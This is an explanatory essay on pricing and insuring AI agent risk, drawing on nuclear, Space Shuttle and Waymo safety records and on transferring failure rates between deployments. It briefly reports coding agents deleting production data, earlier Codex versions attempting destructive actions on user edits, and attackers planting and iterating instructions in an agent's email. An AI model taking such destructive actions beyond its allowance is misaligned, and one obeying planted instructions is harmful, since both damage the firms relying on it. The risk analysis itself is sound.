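The word "agent" covers very different risks. Trout and colleagues contrast a start-up's internal coding agent, which might delete a codebase, with a voice agent that might give a bank's customers harmful financial advice. Even two similar voice agents can differ greatly in their safeguards. An insurer that charges every customer the same risks adverse selection, in which the safest customers decide the cover is too expensive and leave, making the remaining group riskier.

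Finally, many customers could have losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Elsewhere they give the figure as the combined share that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold of the market for businesses' access to models, a different measure that also shows a concentrated market. They point out that each provider has several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a second provider ready. A second provider helps during an outage, but not after an agent has deleted data.

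Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients and expects an average of 30 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the yearly number will usually be between 20 and 40. Suppose instead that one year in 50 brings a faulty model update that causes losses at half the clients. The average can still be 30, with about 20 claims in an ordinary year and 500 in a bad one. The insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year, and it may not know that such years exist. There is an 82% chance that its first ten years will not include one, in which case its records will average about 20 claims a year, a third too low. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clients does not reduce the part of the risk that comes from a shared shock.

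### Using tests in place of claims

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers treat test results as "quasiactuarial data" until they have enough claims. Insurers would estimate loss frequency from tests under normal working conditions. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, would help them estimate severity. Unlike an industry average, the results would describe the current version of the customer's own system. Insurers would repeat the tests regularly and charge less when the results were good. Such discounts have precedents in other kinds of insurance. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security.

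To estimate claims from tests, an insurer needs tests with the same mix of tasks, tools and permissions as the customer's real work, a grader that detects the failures, and knowledge of how often a failure leads to a claim. The evidence on whether tests predict failure rates is mixed. For example, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. An insurer that tests a customer's agent will usually have much less data than OpenAI.

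Rare losses are also hard to price, since even 30,000 tasks without a loss would not rule out a rate of 12 data losses a year at the imaginary firm. To set a useful premium, the insurer would have to test each step of the failure path separately, and it could still miss a cause that makes several steps fail together.

Trout and colleagues also say that red teaming bounds the upper end of severity. A successful attack shows that a loss of that size is possible, but red teaming can't rule out a larger loss, because another team might succeed where the first one failed.

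The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author, has an interest in this proposal because it both sells insurance and issues a standard for AI agents. Certification requires customers to pass tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues expect the early years of frequent audits to reveal which tests best predict claims. Insurers could find out by recording each customer's scores when a policy starts and comparing them with later claims.

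### Whether actuaries need new methods

One objection is that none of this is new to actuaries, who have long priced sparse and correlated losses. They can pool claims from several insurers, set low limits, and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier actuarial research on correlated losses and scarce data in cyber insurance. An interviewee in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Insurance for AI?* similarly says that what a policy covers may stay the same while the causes of loss change, so actuaries will have to adjust their models.

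Schneider and Lukasz Szpruch argue in *The New Frontier* that insurers need to rethink how they measure and manage risk for AI systems that plan and act for themselves. Szpruch is also the lead author of *Insuring AI* (2025), a paper on using insurance to encourage safe deployment. He joined a panel held by the trade association techUK (2026) that discussed cyber insurance, where even 15 to 20 years of incident data have had limited predictive value.

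The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Coverage limits and reinsurance will protect an insurer whose estimates of agent risk are poor, as they do for hurricanes. But neither measures how often an agent will fail, so the insurer still needs a source for that figure.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence on whether insurers can do well with poor data. Trout and colleagues report that the most successful quarter of large US cyber insurers paid out an average of only 29% of their premiums in claims, and that the gap between the best and worst quarters widened during a surge of ransomware in 2020. They take this as a sign that choosing customers carefully and advising them reduces losses. But sorting insurers by their results always produces a gap between top and bottom, even if they differ only in luck. More persuasive evidence comes from a survey of German businesses, which found that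 cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% at insured firms and by 250% across the economy, although firms that buy insurance may have been more careful from the start.

### Pricing from logs of an agent's actions

Xu and colleagues would price each task from its trace, the log of what the agent did. They score each action on factors such as how hard it is to undo and how much it affects. Reading a file, for example, scores zero because it changes nothing. They then combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

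In one of their examples, a coding agent changes a production database without a trial run. They put the chance of a loss at 22.1% and the amount at stake at $29,200, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. The premium adds 5% to this, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases and a fixed $50:

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

Under the same study's assumptions, a human review costs a coding company about $80, so having somebody check the command would be far cheaper than insuring it. Xu and colleagues note more generally that accurately priced insurance moves a loss from the customer to the insurer but doesn't prevent it.

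Xu and colleagues ran their main test on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A single premium for everyone who used the same product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 a task, while pricing from traces missed it by $569. However, the simulation builds in much of this advantage. For each task, they drew a hidden probability of failure, generated the trace by adding a little random noise to it, and used the trace to estimate the same probability. The estimates ranked the tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the score did much worse. Given one task that failed and one that succeeded, it rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

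The loss sizes are also assumptions. Xu and colleagues based them on 31 public cases, not on insurance claims. An expert who reviewed 300 traces accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but people tend to agree with answers that are already filled in. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the loss is fully endorsed in 54% of cases and partly endorsed in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review does not confirm the dollar amounts.

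A second test, on 1,000 real coding traces, applied review or other controls to the riskiest 19% of tasks. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%. But no money was at stake in these tests. The calculation assigns a loss to each trace and assumes that a control prevents a set share of that loss.

Xu and colleagues present the results as a way to compare policies, not as final insurance rates. Their case against a single premium is still convincing, because it requires only that some customers have much more to lose than others. In the simulation, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, and as they left, the premium for everyone else rose. Adding a large charge for extreme losses also raised the chance that premiums would cover claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance.

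### Policies and exclusions on the market

Many insurers have started to exclude AI from their existing policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, filed optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover harm to other people. The exclusions took effect in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI, which Trout and colleagues reproduce, includes any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, such as text or code. This is broad enough to include coding agents as well as chatbots. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and by mid-2026 US regulators had approved over 80% of such filings.

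Other insurers now offer explicit cover for AI, either added to an existing policy or as a separate one. The separate policies cover risks such as fabricated answers, data leaks and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times that much.

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells guarantees of an AI system's performance. Data Science Conversations, a podcast, describes one version for companies that use AI internally and another for vendors that want to reassure their customers. One guarantee is for 99.9% performance in detecting credit card fraud. A system that does one task with a measurable error rate is much easier to price than an agent that can edit files and run commands. Even for such systems, Munich Re has to deal with limited data, performance that declines over time and clients who rely on similar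 models.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions, using insurers' public materials. It finds that current products do not appear to base premiums on how a customer configures its agent, although an insurer could refuse customers whose configuration is dangerous. At the imaginary firm, a premium set without considering over-broad credentials could be too low by a factor of 40.

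Policy wording can also change what an insurer owes. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, since those could affect thousands of customers at once. But it may be hard to tell what caused a loss. At PocketOS, the agent, the customer and the hosting company all contributed to the deletion. An insurer would need detailed logs to argue that a fault in the model caused the loss.

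The policy must also state whether several related failures count as one loss. Suppose a faulty update leads to ten deletions that cost a customer $150,000 each, and the policy has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $1 million per loss. If the deletions count as ten losses, the insurer pays $50,000 for each, or $500,000 in total. If they count as one loss of $1.5 million, the insurer pays the $1 million limit.

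### Catastrophe models

Insurers also use failure-path models, most of all for natural disasters. Until the early 1990s, US property insurers mostly based their hurricane premiums on average past losses. Then Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, cost insurers more than $15 billion and drove several out of business. Past losses were a poor guide because few strong hurricanes had hit south Florida in the previous 25 years, while people had kept building there. Applied Insurance Research, which simulated storms on a computer, estimated within hours that the losses could exceed $13 billion. Insurers widely adopted such models afterwards.

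A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible storms, each with a frequency. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every insured building, the damage that wind would do to that type of building, and the amount the insurer would owe under the policy. The results give an average yearly loss and the loss the insurer should expect to exceed only once in, say, 100 years. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, 2026) describes these models as a chain of physical reasoning, with each link based on established science.

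An insurer could build a similar model for agents. Suppose it has 10,000 clients and a model provider releases a faulty update. Of the clients, 40% use that provider, 25% of those let their agents delete production data, and at 30% of those the approvals and backups both fail. If each loss costs $500,000, the total is:

10,000 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 × $500,000 = $150 million

A $150 million loss that happens once in 50 years adds only $3 million to the average yearly loss, but the insurer must be able to pay the full amount in one year. The insurer can also use the model to find ways to reduce that amount, such as requiring separate backups or limiting how many clients depend on one provider.

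The main weakness is the once-in-50-years figure, because faulty updates have no equivalent of the physics and long record of storms that hurricane modellers use. Insurers could at least measure some of the other inputs. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same providers, cloud companies or tools. They want modelling firms to produce AI scenarios with estimates of 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses, as Lloyd's and Cambridge researchers have done for cyberattacks. For now, insurers control these risks with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

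### Nuclear insurance in the 1970s

Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power to show that insurers can price a new technology with very little data. They call nuclear insurers' pricing "remarkably accurate" by at least the 1970s. The insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000, which was much too low. Trout and colleagues take this history from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), by their own lead author. In a related article, Trout says that the research behind it was done before Trout joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and that the company did not fund it.

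This evidence suggests that an estimate can be of the right order of magnitude, but accurate pricing requires more precision. Such an estimate can still be wrong by a factor of three, which would ruin an insurer that charged too little. There are also few accidents to check it against. Even if one had occurred in 400 reactor-years, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about one in 70 reactor-years to one in 16,000. The comparison with the government report is fair only if both figures refer to the same kind of accident.

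Premiums also depend on more than how often accidents happen. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators realised they had large uninsured risks of damage to their own property, and set up a mutual insurer to cover them. So even if the premiums of the 1970s were about right for the cover insurers sold, that cover left out much of what an accident could cost.

Trout and colleagues give some of the credit to insurers' engineers, who inspected the plants in person. The nearest equivalent for agents would be regular audits and tests. But a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so an inspector's findings can stay useful for years. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents. The shorter cycle would let insurers learn from their mistakes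 sooner, but inspections would go out of date much faster.

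## Track records in nuclear power, spaceflight and automated driving

In the 1970s, insurers and engineers used different methods to estimate the risk of a nuclear accident, and accidents later tested both. The Space Shuttle and driverless cars allow similar comparisons. All three technologies have a long public record of accidents and use, which AI agents still lack.

### The Reactor Safety Study

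Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, directed a study of how often a commercial reactor's core would melt. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Stephen Hanauer, an official who supported the idea, had wondered beforehand whether anyone should attempt it "till we really know how", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Rasmussen, combined event trees and fault trees to analyse thousands of accident sequences. It estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way, or from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

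Nobody could have reached that figure by counting core melts. Reactors of the type the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without one, which by the 3/n rule showed only that the rate was probably below one in 67 per reactor-year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference came entirely from the trees.

The team accepted that it could not prove its list of sequences was complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would change the total much. It also warned against using the figure to predict accidents in the year 2000, because reactors built by then would be different and, the team expected, safer.

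In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the team had understated its uncertainty. Data were sparse, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures. Other weaknesses made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the calculation did not account for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

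One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, had a more basic doubt about whether such an analysis could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. If he was right, the trees could not reliably improve on the simple count.

The regulator then stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, according to a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. The nuclear industry's researchers replied that the figure was more likely too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* puts the study's average estimate too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But it finds the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the study's defenders largely agreed with its critics that it had understated the uncertainty.

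### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The instruments led the operators to think that the valve had closed and the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

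The accident combined an unplanned shutdown, a small coolant leak and human error. More than three years earlier, Rasmussen's team had used a failure-path model to identify all three as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had since complained that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect this. The model was less accurate about the operators' part in the accident, because analysts at that time mostly modelled people who failed to start a safety system, not people who turned down one that was working.

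The accident also cast doubt on the study's estimate of how often core melts happen. American reactors of this type had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one within that time was about 2%. At the top of the study's range, it was about 10%. The nuclear insurers' estimate of one in 400 seems more accurate, if it covered the same kind of event.

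### Which reactors belong in the count

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, roughly 16,000 of them in reactors cooled by ordinary water, the type Rasmussen's team studied. Five large cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The table shows the rates calculated from these round figures.

| What the analyst counts | Events | One event per | 95% range |
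|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, all designs | 5 | 4,000 reactor-years | Not valid, because three melted together |
| Accidents, all designs | 3 | 6,700 reactor-years | 2,300 to 32,000 |
| Accidents, ordinary water-cooled reactors | 2 | 8,000 reactor-years | 2,200 to 66,000 |

The case against pooling all reactor designs rests mainly on Chernobyl. Its reactor was a Soviet type that could become unstable at low power, and it had no full containment building. An American utility could reasonably argue that Chernobyl's accident rate does not apply to its own plants.

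The case for pooling is that every accident looks exceptional afterwards. If analysts exclude Chernobyl for its design, Three Mile Island for its operators' training and Fukushima for its tsunami, they have no accidents left and will conclude that reactors are safe. They can avoid this by choosing which designs to include for reasons that would have applied before the accident, and by also removing the excluded designs' years of safe operation. Excluding designs this way, as in the last row, changes the rate by only about a fifth.

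Both accident rates are higher than the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000, but both ranges include it. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low by a factor of two or three. It gives clearer evidence that the study underestimated the risk from earthquakes. Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. The Fukushima accident later began with an earthquake and a tsunami that disabled the cooling of several reactors at once.

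Manufacturers calculate core-damage frequencies below one in a million reactor-years for some new designs. Supporting such a figure by counting accidents would take about 3 million reactor-years without a core melt, or 150 times the world's operating experience so far.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA launched the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. When the flights began, managers put the chance of such a loss at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to the space news site collectSPACE. At the managers' rate, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

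NASA kept a Critical Items List of potentially disastrous single failures that engineers could not design out. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe the process behind it as qualitative, so the list could not show that the managers' figure was implausible.

Records of earlier rocket flights offered a way to estimate the Space Shuttle's risk. A range safety officer found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. That count included the first flights of new designs, so 1 in 50 seemed fairer for a mature rocket, and special care might bring the rate down to 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so the chance of a booster failure on each flight was about twice these rates.

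NASA later commissioned failure-path models. One, by the contractor SAIC in 1995, gave a central estimate of 1 in 131. After the last flight, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest model, which included what the agency had learned from both accidents, to estimate how risky the earlier flights had been.

| Estimate | Date | Chance of loss per flight | 95% or 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
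| NASA managers | Early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 | None given |
| NASA engineers | Early 1980s | About 1 in 100 | None given |
| All solid-rocket flights, two boosters | By 1986 | About 1 in 12 | None given |
| Mature solid rockets, two boosters | By 1986 | About 1 in 25 | None given |
| SAIC's failure-path model | 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 |
| NASA's retrospective, flights 1 to 9 | 2011 | 1 in 9 | None given |
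| NASA's retrospective, flights 10 to 25 | 2011 | 1 in 10 | None given |
| Record of all 135 flights | 1981–2011 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 |

The engineers' estimate and SAIC's both look accurate against the full record, but that record averages over a risk that changed a great deal. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it then fell in steps after the two accidents, by almost a factor of ten in all. That would put the risk on the last flights at about 1 in 90. The risk could also rise, for instance when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

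The crudest estimate, a count of all solid-rocket failures, was the closest for the early flights. This was partly luck, since the count covered only the boosters. But leaving out the early failures of new designs made an estimate less accurate for a vehicle that was itself new. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have generally failed much more often at first than failure-path models predicted, because the models describe a mature vehicle, after engineers have found and fixed its early faults.

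The retrospective figures may also be too high. If they are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without losing a shuttle. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who know how a system failed may overestimate how likely it was to fail.

### The heat-shield tiles

In work for NASA completed in 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck used a failure-path model to study the thousands of tiles that protected the Shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They divided the tiled surface into zones. For each zone they estimated how likely debris was to hit a tile, how likely a tile was to come loose for other reasons, whether neighbouring tiles would then come loose too, and what would happen to the equipment underneath if the heat got through.

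They estimated the chance of losing a shuttle to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. About 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of that risk, and the most critical tiles were not all in the hottest places. NASA could therefore reduce much of the risk by checking a small share of the tiles more carefully. They also attributed roughly 40% of the risk to debris and recommended better control of the insulation that could break off the external fuel tank.

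In 2003 a piece of that insulation destroyed Columbia. It hit the front edge of the left wing, which had carbon panels instead of tiles, so the accident lay just outside the study's model. The study had correctly identified the source of the danger, and NASA would have benefited from asking what else the insulation might hit. Insulation had also come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, treats such near misses as important data and warns against taking them as a sign that the system can tolerate the failure.

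### How many miles would demonstrate safety

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. Crashes on American roads were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the distance a fleet would have to cover without a death is:

3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. To measure the cars' own death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them.

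Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost the first of these distances. The company still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It instead compares injuries, which are much more common.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

The most thorough independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Operators had to report any contact, however slight, while people often don't report even serious crashes to the police. So the researchers removed duplicates, read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would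 have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the 736 remaining crashes, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver.

The Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table lists these rates alongside Waymo's own figures and those from an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises that study. Except in the first row, the ranges reflect only the number of crashes or claims and treat the human rate as exact.

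| Outcome | Waymo miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person would report (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million | 68% | 60–75% |
| Crashes with any injury (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 95% | 85–99% |
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | 88% | 77–95% |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | 92% | 71–99% |

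The serious-injury figure rests on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, and the last row rests on two claims. Even so, every range is far from zero. Crash reports and insurance claims have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another study of the same reports would be. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash without using mileage, so it can't give a rate, but its results point in the same direction.

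*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a trade association of insurers still wants credible claims data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average human driver does not make a car "safe", because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. About half the Waymo cars in their reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on how many people were in its car, also fell by 82%.

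How Waymo's driverless cars compare with human drivers depends heavily on which human driving is counted. Teoh and colleagues used all driving in the same urban areas except on freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. Waymo also leaves out freeways, but gives more weight to the streets its cars use most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The two sources also cover different years and define injury crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues found a larger reduction in injury crashes in Phoenix (81%) than in San Francisco (76%), while Waymo found a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%).

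So the finding that Waymo's cars crash less is robust, but the ranking of cities is not. These results don't apply to other companies. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the study but did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a comparable rate.

### A new city and a new software version

Waymo's figures for five areas give some idea of how well a crash rate carries over to a new area. Its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, less than a twofold difference, while the human rate varies more than threefold. As a result, Waymo's rate ranges from 10% to 35% of the human rate. Based on these figures, Waymo's own crash rate would predict its rate in a new area better than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers would, though five areas are too few to establish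 a rule.

Early results from a new city can be misleading. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes in about half a million miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

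Jang applies insurers' credibility weighting to 648 crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. Each city's own record gets a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46, so even for the city with the best data, less than half of the estimate comes from its own record. Jang also tried basing a new city's estimate more heavily on data from places with similar roads and traffic. This should help in principle, but Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect the advantage.

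Software is even harder to assess from a track record. Jang points out that each release changes the risk suddenly, and that standard methods cannot represent such changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because each version has too few on its own, and relies on a separate approval process before each release. Its record is therefore better evidence about that approval process than about any one version.

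A new version can quickly build up its own record for common outcomes. If one doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, Waymo would have about a 70% chance of seeing a clear excess after 10 million miles, which its fleet now covers in less than three weeks. But the fleet averages only about one serious-injury crash in 90 million miles, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for a year or more.

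### Where AI agents differ

The reactor and tile studies identified important sources of danger before the accidents but could not establish the frequencies with much confidence. This is a reason to use failure-path models to decide what to fix, but it does not prove that they usually find the right problems, since people remember these two studies partly because accidents followed. The driving data show that counting works well for common outcomes when somebody records the exposure and chooses a fair comparison. AI agents differ from all three technologies in ways that make both methods harder to use.

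Copies of an agent can fail together, for example after a faulty update. A worn-out pump at one reactor usually doesn't affect another, although a single tsunami disabled several reactors at Fukushima. The rate of widespread failures caused by updates should be measured per update, not per task. If a vendor has released 60 updates without such a failure, the 3/n rule supports only the conclusion that fewer than 5% of updates probably cause one, even if customers have completed a billion tasks. A faulty update could also affect many driverless cars at once, and a low crash rate per mile is little evidence against that risk.

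Agents also change within months. If the imaginary firm's vendor replaces the model every three months, each version does about 30,000 tasks there. At the firm's original rates, each version would issue about 15 wrong destructive commands but cause only 0.075 permanent losses on average. The firm could therefore detect a large change in the first step of the failure path but would learn almost nothing about the last. A new version may also be less reliable than a mature one, as the Shuttle was on its early flights.

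Some failures of agents involve an adversary who, unlike the rain a driverless car encounters, can search for weaknesses. Somebody who plants instructions in an agent's email can try many versions and reuse whichever works. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes methods that model an opponent's choices. They work best with a few opponents whose aims and abilities the analyst knows fairly well, and are hard to apply to opportunists. A firm whose agent reads email from strangers mostly faces opportunists. If none of them has tried to misuse the agent yet, its clean record is of very little use in predicting what will happen when one does.

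## Carrying an estimate from one deployment to another

A vendor's test results, another customer's incident rate and a firm's own record from last year all come from deployments that differ from the one the firm wants to assess. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for using test results to predict behaviour in use. The test must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance, its inputs must resemble those of the deployment, and a good result must reflect a property of the system that holds beyond the test items. More data helps mainly with the first condition, while the other two depend on what changed between the test and the deployment.

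An analyst can adjust a failure rate for a new mix of tasks, as long as the rate for each type of task stays the same. An analyst can adjust a failure-path model for more kinds of change by remeasuring the steps that changed and keeping the other estimates. This works only if the model still includes every important path to harm.

### Reweighting a rate for a new mix of tasks

An overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type of task:

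overall rate = (share of type 1 × rate for type 1) + (share of type 2 × rate for type 2) + …

The shares make up the operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave a systematic way to work out a profile and use it to focus development and testing on the most-used functions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. A vendor may care about every kind of task, while a Python developer cares only about Python, and a benchmark's mix of tasks may suit neither.

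Suppose the imaginary firm's agent wrongly issues a destructive command on 0.0001 of routine tasks and 0.0041 of maintenance tasks. With 90% routine work, the overall rate is the firm's original figure:

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.0041) = 0.0005

A second firm uses the same agent for equal amounts of each:

(0.5 × 0.0001) + (0.5 × 0.0041) = 0.0021

The second firm's rate is 4.2 times as high, although the agent is no worse at either type of task.

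The second firm can estimate its own proportions from a small sample of tasks. If 50 of its first 100 tasks are maintenance, the 95% range for the true share is about 40% to 60%, which puts the rate of wrong commands between 0.0017 and 0.0025. Reweighting can't produce a rate for a type of task that the first firm never gave its agent, and the rate is unreliable for a type that the first firm rarely gave it. The old WildChat conversations, for example, produced much larger forecast errors for the failures closest to agent work.

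It is harder to be sure that the failure rate within each task type stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier versions of its coding agent were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI trained the new version to leave such edits alone. If an agent still had this fault, a firm whose engineers edit the same files could see more failures on routine tasks than a firm whose agent works undisturbed, and the task labels would not show why.

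The calculation also assumes that tasks do not affect one another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and say that agents with memory or tools need a different kind of model. If an agent wrongly remembers which database is the test copy, that mistake could cause failures in many later tasks.

### The formal conditions for transfer

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when researchers can apply a causal effect measured in one population to another. They call this transportability. In their first example, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the researchers can multiply the effect at each age in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers of that age, and add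 up the results. The second firm's calculation has the same form, with types of task in place of ages.

In their second example, the researchers know each person's language skills but not their age. Skill is related to age but does not change how anyone responds to the treatment. If New Yorkers are more skilled only because they learn languages at a younger age, the result from Los Angeles applies without adjustment, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If they are more skilled because they are older, the effect in New York may be different. The figures for skill could be identical in both cases, so the researchers can't choose the right formula without knowing why the cities differ.

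Task labels can mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent issues wrong commands on 0.005 of the tasks that touch live data and never on any others. At the first firm, 2% of routine tasks and 82% of maintenance tasks touch live data, which gives the rates of 0.0001 and 0.0041. The second firm does most of its maintenance on copies, so only 20% of those tasks touch live data. Its true rate is:

(0.5 × 0.02 × 0.005) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.005) = 0.00055

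Reweighting by label gave 0.0021, almost four times too high. Sorting the tasks by whether they touch live data would have given the firms the right answer.

To keep track of such differences, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. They assume that unmarked variables work the same way in both. For the database case, the diagram runs from the type of task to the wrong command, the approval, the backup and the loss. If the analyst marks only the type of task, reweighting is enough. If the analyst also marks the approval, it has to be measured at the second firm. If every variable is marked, the first firm's data can't help estimate the risk at the second.

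Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A general warning that results may not carry over is safe because it commits nobody to anything. Leaving "backup fails" unmarked makes a specific claim that the second firm can check with a few restore tests.

To use the method, an analyst must know where the two places may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim do not directly address small samples or uncertainty about the diagram itself, and they mostly assume that both places share the same diagram. An analyst who knows about a new path to harm can draw and measure it, but can't use the mathematics to find a path that nobody has drawn.

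### The database case after three changes

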